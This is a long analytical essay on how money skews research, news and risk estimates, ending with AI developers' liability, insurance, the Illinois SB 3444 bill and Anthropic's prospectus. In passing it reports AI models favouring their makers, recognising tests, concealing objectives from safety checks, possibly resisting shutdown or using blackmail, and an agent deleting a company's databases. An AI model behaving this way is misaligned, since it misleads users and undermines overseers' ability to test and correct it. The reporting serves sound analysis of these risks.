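Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns funding at random, but the differences can be much larger. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion. A review's quality, topic, publication date and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

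The industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, in which case its money changed nobody's mind. The 94% therefore cannot be taken as the effect of money on an individual scientist. This makes little difference to a reader who wants to know whether passive smoking is harmful, because the reviews are just as lopsided either way.

Sponsorship seems to have a much smaller effect on clinical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. In the passive smoking reviews, the reassuring conclusion was seven times as common among authors with industry ties. Reviewers have more room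 to reach the conclusion they prefer because they decide which studies to believe, whereas a trial follows a protocol and its result is a count of patients.

The manufacturers' trials looked no worse than the others by the usual standards, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The advantage must come mostly from decisions that these standards do not cover.

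A sponsor can influence a trial's result by choosing what its drug is compared with. Suppose two painkillers each help 60% of patients at their best dose and 40% at half that dose. A trial that compares a full dose of the sponsor's drug with a half dose of its rival will find that the sponsor's drug works better, and every figure in the report will be true. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials paid for by a manufacturer, the sponsor's drug did better. Their paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes results that can't all reflect which drug is best.

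A firm can also understate a hazard by choosing which questions its research money goes to. Cigarette makers paid for competent research into other possible causes of lung cancer. Each finding could be correct, but together they made smoking look like only one of many possible causes.

A sponsor can bias a field without influencing any scientist in it. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) showed this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using a computer simulation of scientists who honestly prefer different methods. In the simulation, a company funds the scientists whose method happens to favour its product. The funding lets them publish more, and universities hire more scientists who use that method, until most of the field uses it.

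One real example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, and others by whether patients lived longer. Manufacturers had good reason to fund the researchers who looked only at heartbeat. A large trial finally compared death rates in 1989, and patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

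### Advertisers and the news

The newspapers that played down the San Francisco earthquake left few records of why, but researchers can count what a publication prints and compare it with who advertises in it.

In *Cigarette Advertising and Magazine Coverage of the Hazards of Smoking* (1992), Kenneth Warner, Linda Goldenhar and Catherine McLaughlin studied issues of 99 American magazines from 25 of the years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9% chance of running an article on the dangers of smoking, and a magazine with them had an 8.3% chance. The evidence was clearest for women's magazines, where the chances were 11.1% without cigarette advertisements and 5.0% with them.

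Editors who worry about smoking might both refuse cigarette advertisements and commission articles about the risks, so the advertisements may not be what changes the coverage. Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem better in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* by studying American newspapers, which carry advertisements from several carmakers and report on safety recalls by all of them. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by the manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, a difference that an editor's general interest in car safety can't explain.

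The bias was weaker where newspapers competed for readers, and stronger where they were losing advertisers to websites. Beattie and colleagues also found some evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

A recall puts a defect on the public record, so researchers can see which newspapers ignored it. Nobody issues a recall for a dam that has not failed, so if a newspaper never investigates one because the dam's owner is a big advertiser, researchers have no such record with which to detect the missing coverage.

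### AI models on their own makers

Many people now ask an AI model about the news, including news about the company that built it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are lenient towards their makers. They selected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They used 25 prompts, such as asking whether the article was right or how the reader should change his dealings with the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. Finke and Casper registered their main hypotheses and methods before running the experiment.

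Raw averages would mislead, because some models are more favourable than others about everything and some stories are more damaging. Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to that company after adjusting for the model, the story, the prompt and the judge. They call this *partiality*. It would be 1 if a model were as favourable as possible to its maker and as harsh as possible to everyone else, and −1 if it did the reverse.

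| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The four positive results are very unlikely to be due to chance. On the five-point scale, xAI's models favoured xAI by about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI by about 0.14. Nobody would notice a tilt of 0.14 in a single answer, but it recurs across a great many conversations.

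The results hardly changed after allowing for the chance that models cast doubt on stories that broke after their training ended. Finke and Casper also found no sign that the models scoring the answers favoured their own makers.

It is harder to know how the models behave when nobody is testing them. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, or tied for least partial, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from two of Anthropic's models included a remark that the model might be being tested. Anthropic's models also seemed to express doubt that a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. But some answers from the same two models included a warning that Anthropic had made the model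 and that the user should discount its view accordingly. No other model's answers included such a warning.

Partiality is also a relative measure. It shows that Grok, xAI's model, treats xAI more favourably than other companies' models do, and more favourably than it treats other companies, but it doesn't show which account of a story is fairest.

Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that a company may have trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. They note that Anthropic tells its model Claude, in published guidelines, to be careful about causing the company reputational harm. This is weak evidence, because the passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, and discussing a critical article is hardly that sort of action. There is better evidence from xAI, whose head of engineering acknowledged in February 2025 that someone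 there had changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources accusing Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

A company could also make its models partial by accident, for example by training them on text written by its own employees, who tend to think well of it. Or a model that knows who made it might come to protect its maker's reputation to preserve itself, without anyone training it to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The accidental one requires the fewest assumptions, and it would resemble sponsored research that favours the company even though every scientist is honest.

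### From small stakes to rare disasters

No participant in these studies had to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, and a bias in such estimates would be hard to detect in a laboratory. In Mayraz's model, wishful thinking multiplies the odds of an unwelcome event by some factor. If it halves them, a person who should say 50% will say 33%, which is easy to notice, but a person who should say 1% will say 0.5%, and an experimenter would need a very large sample to detect the difference. The smaller error can matter just as much. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, a precaution that costs $7 million a year and would certainly prevent it is worth buying if the annual chance of disaster is 1%, but not if it is 0.5%.

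The bias is likely to be at least as strong for such disasters. The evidence about them is ambiguous, which made wishful thinking worse in the laboratory. Managers may also never find out whether they were right. Christoph Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, gave people hints about how they had done on an intelligence test. Those who expected to learn their result straight away treated good and bad hints alike, while those who did not expect to learn it gave more weight to the good ones. A manager who will probably retire before any disaster is more like the second group.

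But results from stakes of a few pounds can't safely be extrapolated to stakes of a few million. Taken literally, Mayraz's formula implies that a manager with a fortune at stake would be almost certain that whatever suited him was true, yet TEPCO's engineers recommended a seawall even though their company had a great deal to lose. Firms can also do things that a student in an experiment cannot, such as paying for better measurements, which should reduce both the uncertainty and the bias. For a rare disaster, however, those measurements may not exist, or the firm may prefer not to take them.

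Wishful thinking also doesn't explain why firms in particular would understate a risk. The families living below a dam have even more reason than its owner to hope it will hold, so on Mayraz's account they should underestimate the danger too. The experiments with advisers and the studies of sponsorship better show how the owner differs from the families. He has employees and consultants who see the evidence from his side, and he can decide which studies are done.

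## Who would pay for a catastrophe caused by AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models can write software, analyse research and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks as "agents" with little supervision. The developers design the training but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

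The developers and many outside researchers fear that criminals or governments could use a model to carry out a very large cyberattack or design a biological weapon, and that people could lose control of a model. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, summarises the argument for the fear of losing control. A machine could become much better than people at the things that bring power, its goals might differ from the ones its makers intended, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running and gathers resources. Nobody has recorded any of these catastrophes, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did not come close to one. No released model had caused a society-wide disaster when Häggström wrote. He thinks this is mostly because the models were not yet capable enough, so the clean record is little evidence that more capable successors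 will be safe.

### A $1 trillion firm and a $10 trillion loss

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, many times the cost of the worst nuclear accident imagined in 1957. But the judgment-proof problem depends on the firm's size relative to the harm, and a catastrophe caused by AI could cost more than the firm is worth.

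Suppose a catastrophe caused by AI would do $10 trillion of harm, roughly a third of what the United States produces in a year, and that the firm responsible is worth $1 trillion. A safety measure that cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the firm's owners. If the measure costs $3 billion, the owners are better off without it.

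The victims would collect much less than the $1 trillion that the owners lost, because a company's market value consists mostly of expected profits, which would vanish after such a disaster. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the money from the share sales, it would have had about $240 billion, or 2.4% of the harm in this example. The victims might also have to share that with Anthropic's suppliers, because the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

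Simkovic argues that limited liability is most valuable to investors while a risk is new. Insiders learn about the danger from near misses before the public does, and until the public learns of it too, investors have something like free insurance. The company also pays out money in dividends and salaries before anyone can claim it.

### Why share prices cannot register extinction

If investors thought there was a 10% chance that an accident would bankrupt a developer next year, a share otherwise worth $100 would sell for about $90, ignoring interest and investors' dislike of risk. But if they thought there was a 10% chance that the developer's model would kill everyone, the share should still sell for $100.

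An investor who sells the share holds cash, which will be just as useless if everybody is dead. If *p* is the probability of extinction, *V* the share's value if people survive, and *P* its price today, then keeping the share is worth (1 − *p*)*V* to the investor and selling it is worth (1 − *p*)*P*. These are equal when *P* = *V*, whatever *p* is. The blog thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's securities, saying that "the stock and the bond perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

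Fear of extinction could still affect prices indirectly. People who expected to die soon might spend their savings, which would lower the price of nearly every long-lived asset, and governments might restrict AI developers. But a developer's high share price is not evidence that its shareholders consider extinction unlikely.

Market prices can reflect a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but the developer's own share price would reflect only a small part of the damage. If an index fund has 3% of its money in the developer, a $10 trillion disaster would also hit the companies in the other 97%. People who save through such funds should therefore want more spent on safety than investors who own shares only in the developer. But they may have little say. At Anthropic, for example, the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, which also lets them overrule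 shareholders who want less caution.

### What the law would make a developer pay

American law has no settled rule on who would pay for a catastrophe caused by AI. A victim would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product, and it is disputed whether an AI model is a product. For some very dangerous activities, such as blasting, courts make a firm pay however careful it was. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A court could put the training of frontier models in this category, but developers can't be sure whether one would.

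Proving the cause could be harder than proving fault. After an epidemic or a cyberattack, the victims might not know which model the attacker used, or whether he could have carried out the attack without it.

The cases so far concern smaller harms. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, and a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts mostly award compensation for harm that has already happened, so plaintiffs suing over a future catastrophe would have difficulty meeting the requirement to prove harm.

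### What insurers will cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One of its sources put the figure much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims (Insurance Journal (2025)). A year later, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, quoted an insurer who said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million.

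Anthropic admits in its prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to provide enough cover for a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Insurers lack the loss records they need to set premiums for AI risks, and pooling those risks could fail because many claims may arrive at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 companies rely on one AI model that fails once in a century, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money in reserve. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial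 Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss from AI, but not 10,000 claims arising from one provider's error, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) recounts.

Some insurers are preparing to stop covering harm caused by AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the American market, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader clause that excludes any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states by the middle of the year, but Bloomberg Law describes their rollout as limited. AIG told regulators that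 it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had filed, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Meanwhile, leading cyber insurers have added wording that expressly covers AI.

These filings are therefore weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe. Many of the claims they worry about are for things like defamation by a chatbot. Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks insurers now carry are in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which may be more worrying. American insurers covered terrorism in much the same way before September 2001.

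A developer cannot rely on its ordinary insurance policies either. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a developer's cyber policy will not automatically pay when its own agent attacks another company. Its professional liability policy will generally pay only if someone can identify a wrongful act by the developer.

### The Illinois bill

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, an Illinois state senator, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected AI developers from liability for "critical harm". The bill defines this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

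The bill would shield a developer from liability for such harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments. The bill lists what the protocol must describe but sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model.

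SB 3444 was an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival one, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is not strong evidence that it wanted to bear more liability, because experts already thought the bill unlikely to pass.

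OpenAI could reasonably argue that preventing a catastrophe matters more than suing a company that cannot pay for it, and that the promise of immunity gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans. But a state can require these plans without offering immunity, as California and New York have done.

Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness let its model do $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. SB 3444 also set aside no money for victims, whereas the Price-Anderson Act guaranteed some compensation after a nuclear accident.

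A developer's liability would depend heavily on how courts interpreted "recklessly", which the bill does not define. In law it usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a developer that had never tested for a danger would be harder to hold liable than one that had found it and released the model anyway. The required report on risk assessments would only partly reduce this problem, because the developer would choose the assessments.

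Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)). The question, as he described it, did not mention the bill's conditions for the exemption. The bill missed its deadline, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)).

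### Making developers pay in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". He wants to increase developers' liability and has proposed a way to do so even for disasters too large for any firm to pay for. If a developer caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer had risked.

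In the earlier example, $9 trillion of the $10 trillion harm would exceed the firm's value. If releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of that catastrophe, the firm imposes an expected loss of $9 billion on other people. If the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, the court could charge the firm $90 billion for that accident. The firm would expect to pay a tenth of this, or $9 billion, so it would have a reason to count the harm to everyone else.

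The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert witness says 0.01% and another says 1%, the punitive damages could be $9 billion or $900 billion. Even $90 billion would be 900 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. The approach also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first. Still, it would make firms take seriously the near misses that the proof-of-harm rule lets them ignore.

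Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would fit Shavell's theory fairly well, because insurers that cover AI often test the models first and could charge less for safer ones. But Simkovic points out that insurance works only for risks that someone can measure. If a law required more cover than any insurer would sell, it would in practice ban the model. Lawmakers might want a ban, but it would be better to decide on one openly.

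Developers could also insure one another through a fund like the nuclear industry's. But the United States has more than 90 power reactors to share the bill for an accident, and only a handful of frontier developers. If six developers owed $50 billion each, the fund would hold $300 billion, 3% of the $10 trillion loss in the example. The government would have to cover much of the rest, and some people in the industry have already asked it for a backstop. If the chance of that loss were 0.1% a year, covering all of it for free would be a subsidy worth about $10 billion a year.

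David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested a more modest use of insurance. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problems they heard about, but they might also prefer that staff not report problems in writing.

### Founders, staff and investors

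Anthropic's owners include some of the companies it depends on. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic plans to spend about as much on computing services from each. The chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and TSMC bought shares in a separate sale alongside the public offering. Many of the companies that understand frontier AI best therefore profit from its growth, and Google also develops competing models.

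The founders and the largest shareholders must wait up to a year to sell their shares, and most other holders up to 180 days. Ordinary employees could sell as much as 10% of theirs on the first day, when the price closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). An employee with $10 million of shares could have turned about $1 million into cash. Employees who sell keep some of their gains whatever happens to the company, as bank executives did before 2008, though their sales take nothing away from the company or its future victims.

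Some employees have pledged shares to charity. They won't become richer if the price of those shares rises, but they may still want it to rise for the sake of the cause they support. In the experiments, having a side was enough to bias people, so these employees' judgement may be biased even if their motive is generous.

AI developers' share sales cannot show what they expect of AI in the way that the bankers' houses showed what they expected of the housing market. Someone at Anthropic who thought extinction likely would gain no more by selling than any other investor. If he sold, he might be worried about a lawsuit or a fall in the market, or he might want the money to buy a house.

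### The pressure of rivals

Even owners who wanted to spend more on safety would have to consider their competitors. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe caused by either would ruin both. The chance of catastrophe is 3% if both rush out their next models, 2.5% if one delays for more safety work, and 1% if both delay. Delaying costs each firm $5 billion if both do it, but a firm that delays alone loses $150 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains $100 billion. The table adds each firm's expected loss from a catastrophe to these costs.

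| | The rival delays | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The firm delays | loses $15 billion | loses $175 billion |
| The firm rushes | gains $75 billion | loses $30 billion |

The firm does better by rushing, no matter what its rival does, although both would be better off if both delayed. A developer in this situation can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic takes roughly this position in its prospectus, committing to slow down only if the industry does and warning that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones.

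Häggström lists competition among several reasons why developers continue despite the risk. Another is that each company believes the world will be safer if it builds superintelligence first. DeepMind's founders wanted to build it for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI. People who think nobody should build superintelligence are unlikely to found a company to do it, so the decisions may fall to people who are unusually confident in their own caution.

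Spending commitments also make a pause expensive. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it must pay for much of its cloud computing even if it doesn't use it. Its cash would cover those payments for more than three years, so it could survive a pause, but its shareholders would be paying for unused computers while the company lost customers.

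### What a developer has to lose

A developer can lose heavily in an accident far smaller than a $10 trillion catastrophe. If there were a 2% chance each year of an accident that cost a $1 trillion firm half its value, a $3 billion measure that halved this chance would save the firm an expected $5 billion. The firm would buy the measure out of self-interest, and if it also made a catastrophe less likely, everyone else would benefit without paying. Anthropic told investors that a harmful incident could cost it customers and revenue, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

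Customers also have reasons to demand care. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. An AI developer that wants to keep its business customers has to prevent such failures, and a model that stays within set limits at work may also be easier to control when more is at stake.

A developer's commercial interests overlap only partly with preventing a catastrophe. Customers pay for a model that does what they ask, but such a model could also help a terrorist. If a developer blocks dangerous questions about viruses, its customers won't notice any benefit, and biologists will complain about the refusals. A model that is reliable in ordinary work could also fail in a situation that nobody had tested. And the prospect of ruin did not persuade TEPCO to buy watertight doors, because its managers thought ruin was very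 unlikely.

The founders and their families would also die if AI killed everyone, whereas the people who ran Vale did not live below its dam, so the founders have more personal reason to be careful. But a founder might accept a 1% risk of death in return for wealth or a place in history, as some mountaineers do, and the other eight billion people would share the risk without the same rewards. He may also sincerely believe that taking the risk is good for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that later became curable, as he recalled when the company went public (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), and he hopes that AI will speed up such cures.

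Someone who thinks this way may accept a considerable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction from the whole undertaking were below 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases, and several companies are releasing models.

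## What AI developers say about catastrophe

Several AI developers appear to do the opposite of Vale and Japan's nuclear industry, which assured people that their dams and reactors were safe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that only wanted to calm people would probably not have let its chief executive sign it.

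### Who warns and who does not

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has collected statements made by the leaders of the main developers up to November 2025, and most of the table comes from this collection. Amodei's estimate comes from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and the remarks by the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia come from interviews with Wired and the New Yorker.

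| Company | Main business | What its leaders have said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
| OpenAI | AI models | The company called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, which lives mainly on advertising | Demis Hassabis wants the world to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change (2023) |
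| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (2024) |
| Meta | Advertising | Mark Zuckerberg called deception by AI a "longer-term theoretical" risk; his chief AI scientist called fears of extinction "complete B.S." (2024) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) |
| Nvidia | Chips | Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven (2023) |

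Business models partly explain which AI companies talk about extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, and they talk about it more than companies that make most of their money from advertising or office software. But Nvidia has profited from the AI boom more than almost any other company, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the danger. If frightening people reliably sold AI, he would have had as much reason as anyone to do it.

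People at the same company also disagree. Hassabis works for Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Since colleagues have similar financial stakes, the disagreement probably has another cause, such as what each man believed before he took the job.

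Silence is harder to interpret than public statements. The head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, but this may not be his choice, because Beijing has told his company not to talk to the media without approval.

### How Altman's statements changed

Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote a blog post on why people should be afraid of machine intelligence. Neither had an AI company of his own to advertise then, because they didn't found OpenAI, with several others, until the end of 2015. Altman also said that year that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

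Altman's tone later softened. In 2023 he still described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he urged senators to make developers obtain licences. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. That year he also wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

OpenAI had much more revenue to protect by then, so the change suited its interests. Two years of watching AI models do mostly what people asked could also have led someone to the same change, although that record is little evidence about more capable models. Then in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Altman echoed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. His statements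 have therefore followed events about as closely as his company's fortunes. His return to alarm is not conclusive evidence of his motives either, because denying the danger just after those break-ins would have been hard, and a slowdown that binds every rival hurts each company less than slowing down alone.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, Form S-1, that lists risk factors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing it on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A further amendment on 2 November added most of the missing financial figures. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range set eight days earlier.

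Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It admits that some people "within our organization" share this concern. According to CBS News, it also warns that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running.

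Anthropic admits more specific problems with safety testing. In a September draft that reporters saw, it said that models may be aware of its tests, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). In the published version, it says that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It adds that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". (An aligned model pursues the goals its makers intended.) Claude also writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

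If a model behaves well in all of 300 tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 1%. But if the model recognises nine out of ten of them as tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 30 provide any information, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The testers cannot make this correction unless they know how many tests the model recognised.

Few companies in this history volunteered anything comparable. To publish a similar passage in 2009, TEPCO would have had to tell investors that a 15.7-metre tsunami was possible and that its safety case relied on a much lower estimate.

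### Why a long list of risks proves little

Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that US securities law requires companies to disclose risk factors, and that these disclosures also shield them from later liability. Investors can sue over losses caused by a danger the company left out, but if the danger was listed, the company can reply that it warned them.

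Suppose a company thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance of an event after which shareholders could win $50 billion because the company hadn't warned them about it. A paragraph warning of the event saves the company $5 million on average and costs perhaps a few thousand dollars in lawyers' fees. The company will therefore list dangers it considers very unlikely. Reuters notes in another article, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, that a listed outcome is not necessarily one the company expects.

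A warning of this kind should barely change a reader's mind. For example, a company that puts the danger at 10% might be certain to list it, while one that puts it at one in 10,000 might list it 80% of the time. A reader who starts out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to be either kind should, after seeing the warning, raise the chance that it is the first kind from 50% to only about 56%.

Anthropic also had little choice about mentioning extinction in its prospectus. Amodei had given his estimate in public, and if the prospectus had left extinction out, investors could have asked why the company had not told them about it. The filing is therefore not independent evidence of what Anthropic believes.

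The length of a company's list of risks is an even poorer guide to the chance of catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause a global catastrophe. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

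SpaceX is a closer comparison because it owns xAI. About 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in May, are on risk factors, or 14% compared with Anthropic's 28%. Those pages cover rockets as well as AI. SpaceX warned that its planned data centres in orbit "may not achieve commercial viability", although Musk had called the idea "a no-brainer" in January. The company also listed investigations into sexual images that people had made with Grok.

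SpaceX's prospectus was more cautious than its chief executive, while Anthropic's was less alarming than its chief executive, who had estimated the probability that humanity would end. Lawyers write both kinds of document in much the same conditional style, saying that a wide range of events "could" harm the company.

### Does the filing play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering faults. In his view, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

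Statements by Anthropic's staff support him. In September 2026, after a colleague had resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The State of AI, which reported his remarks, argued that talk of extinction had until then had few drawbacks for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors. Its officers would now have to sign a document about the same risk.

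An investor who read that there was concern "within our organization" would probably not guess that the chief executive and the head of alignment science were among those concerned, or that both put the risk at 10% or more. The word "could" is accurate whether the probability is 20% or 0.01%. This wording understates the risk by the definition used for the other firms, because it presents the danger as smaller than the company's best-informed people think it is.

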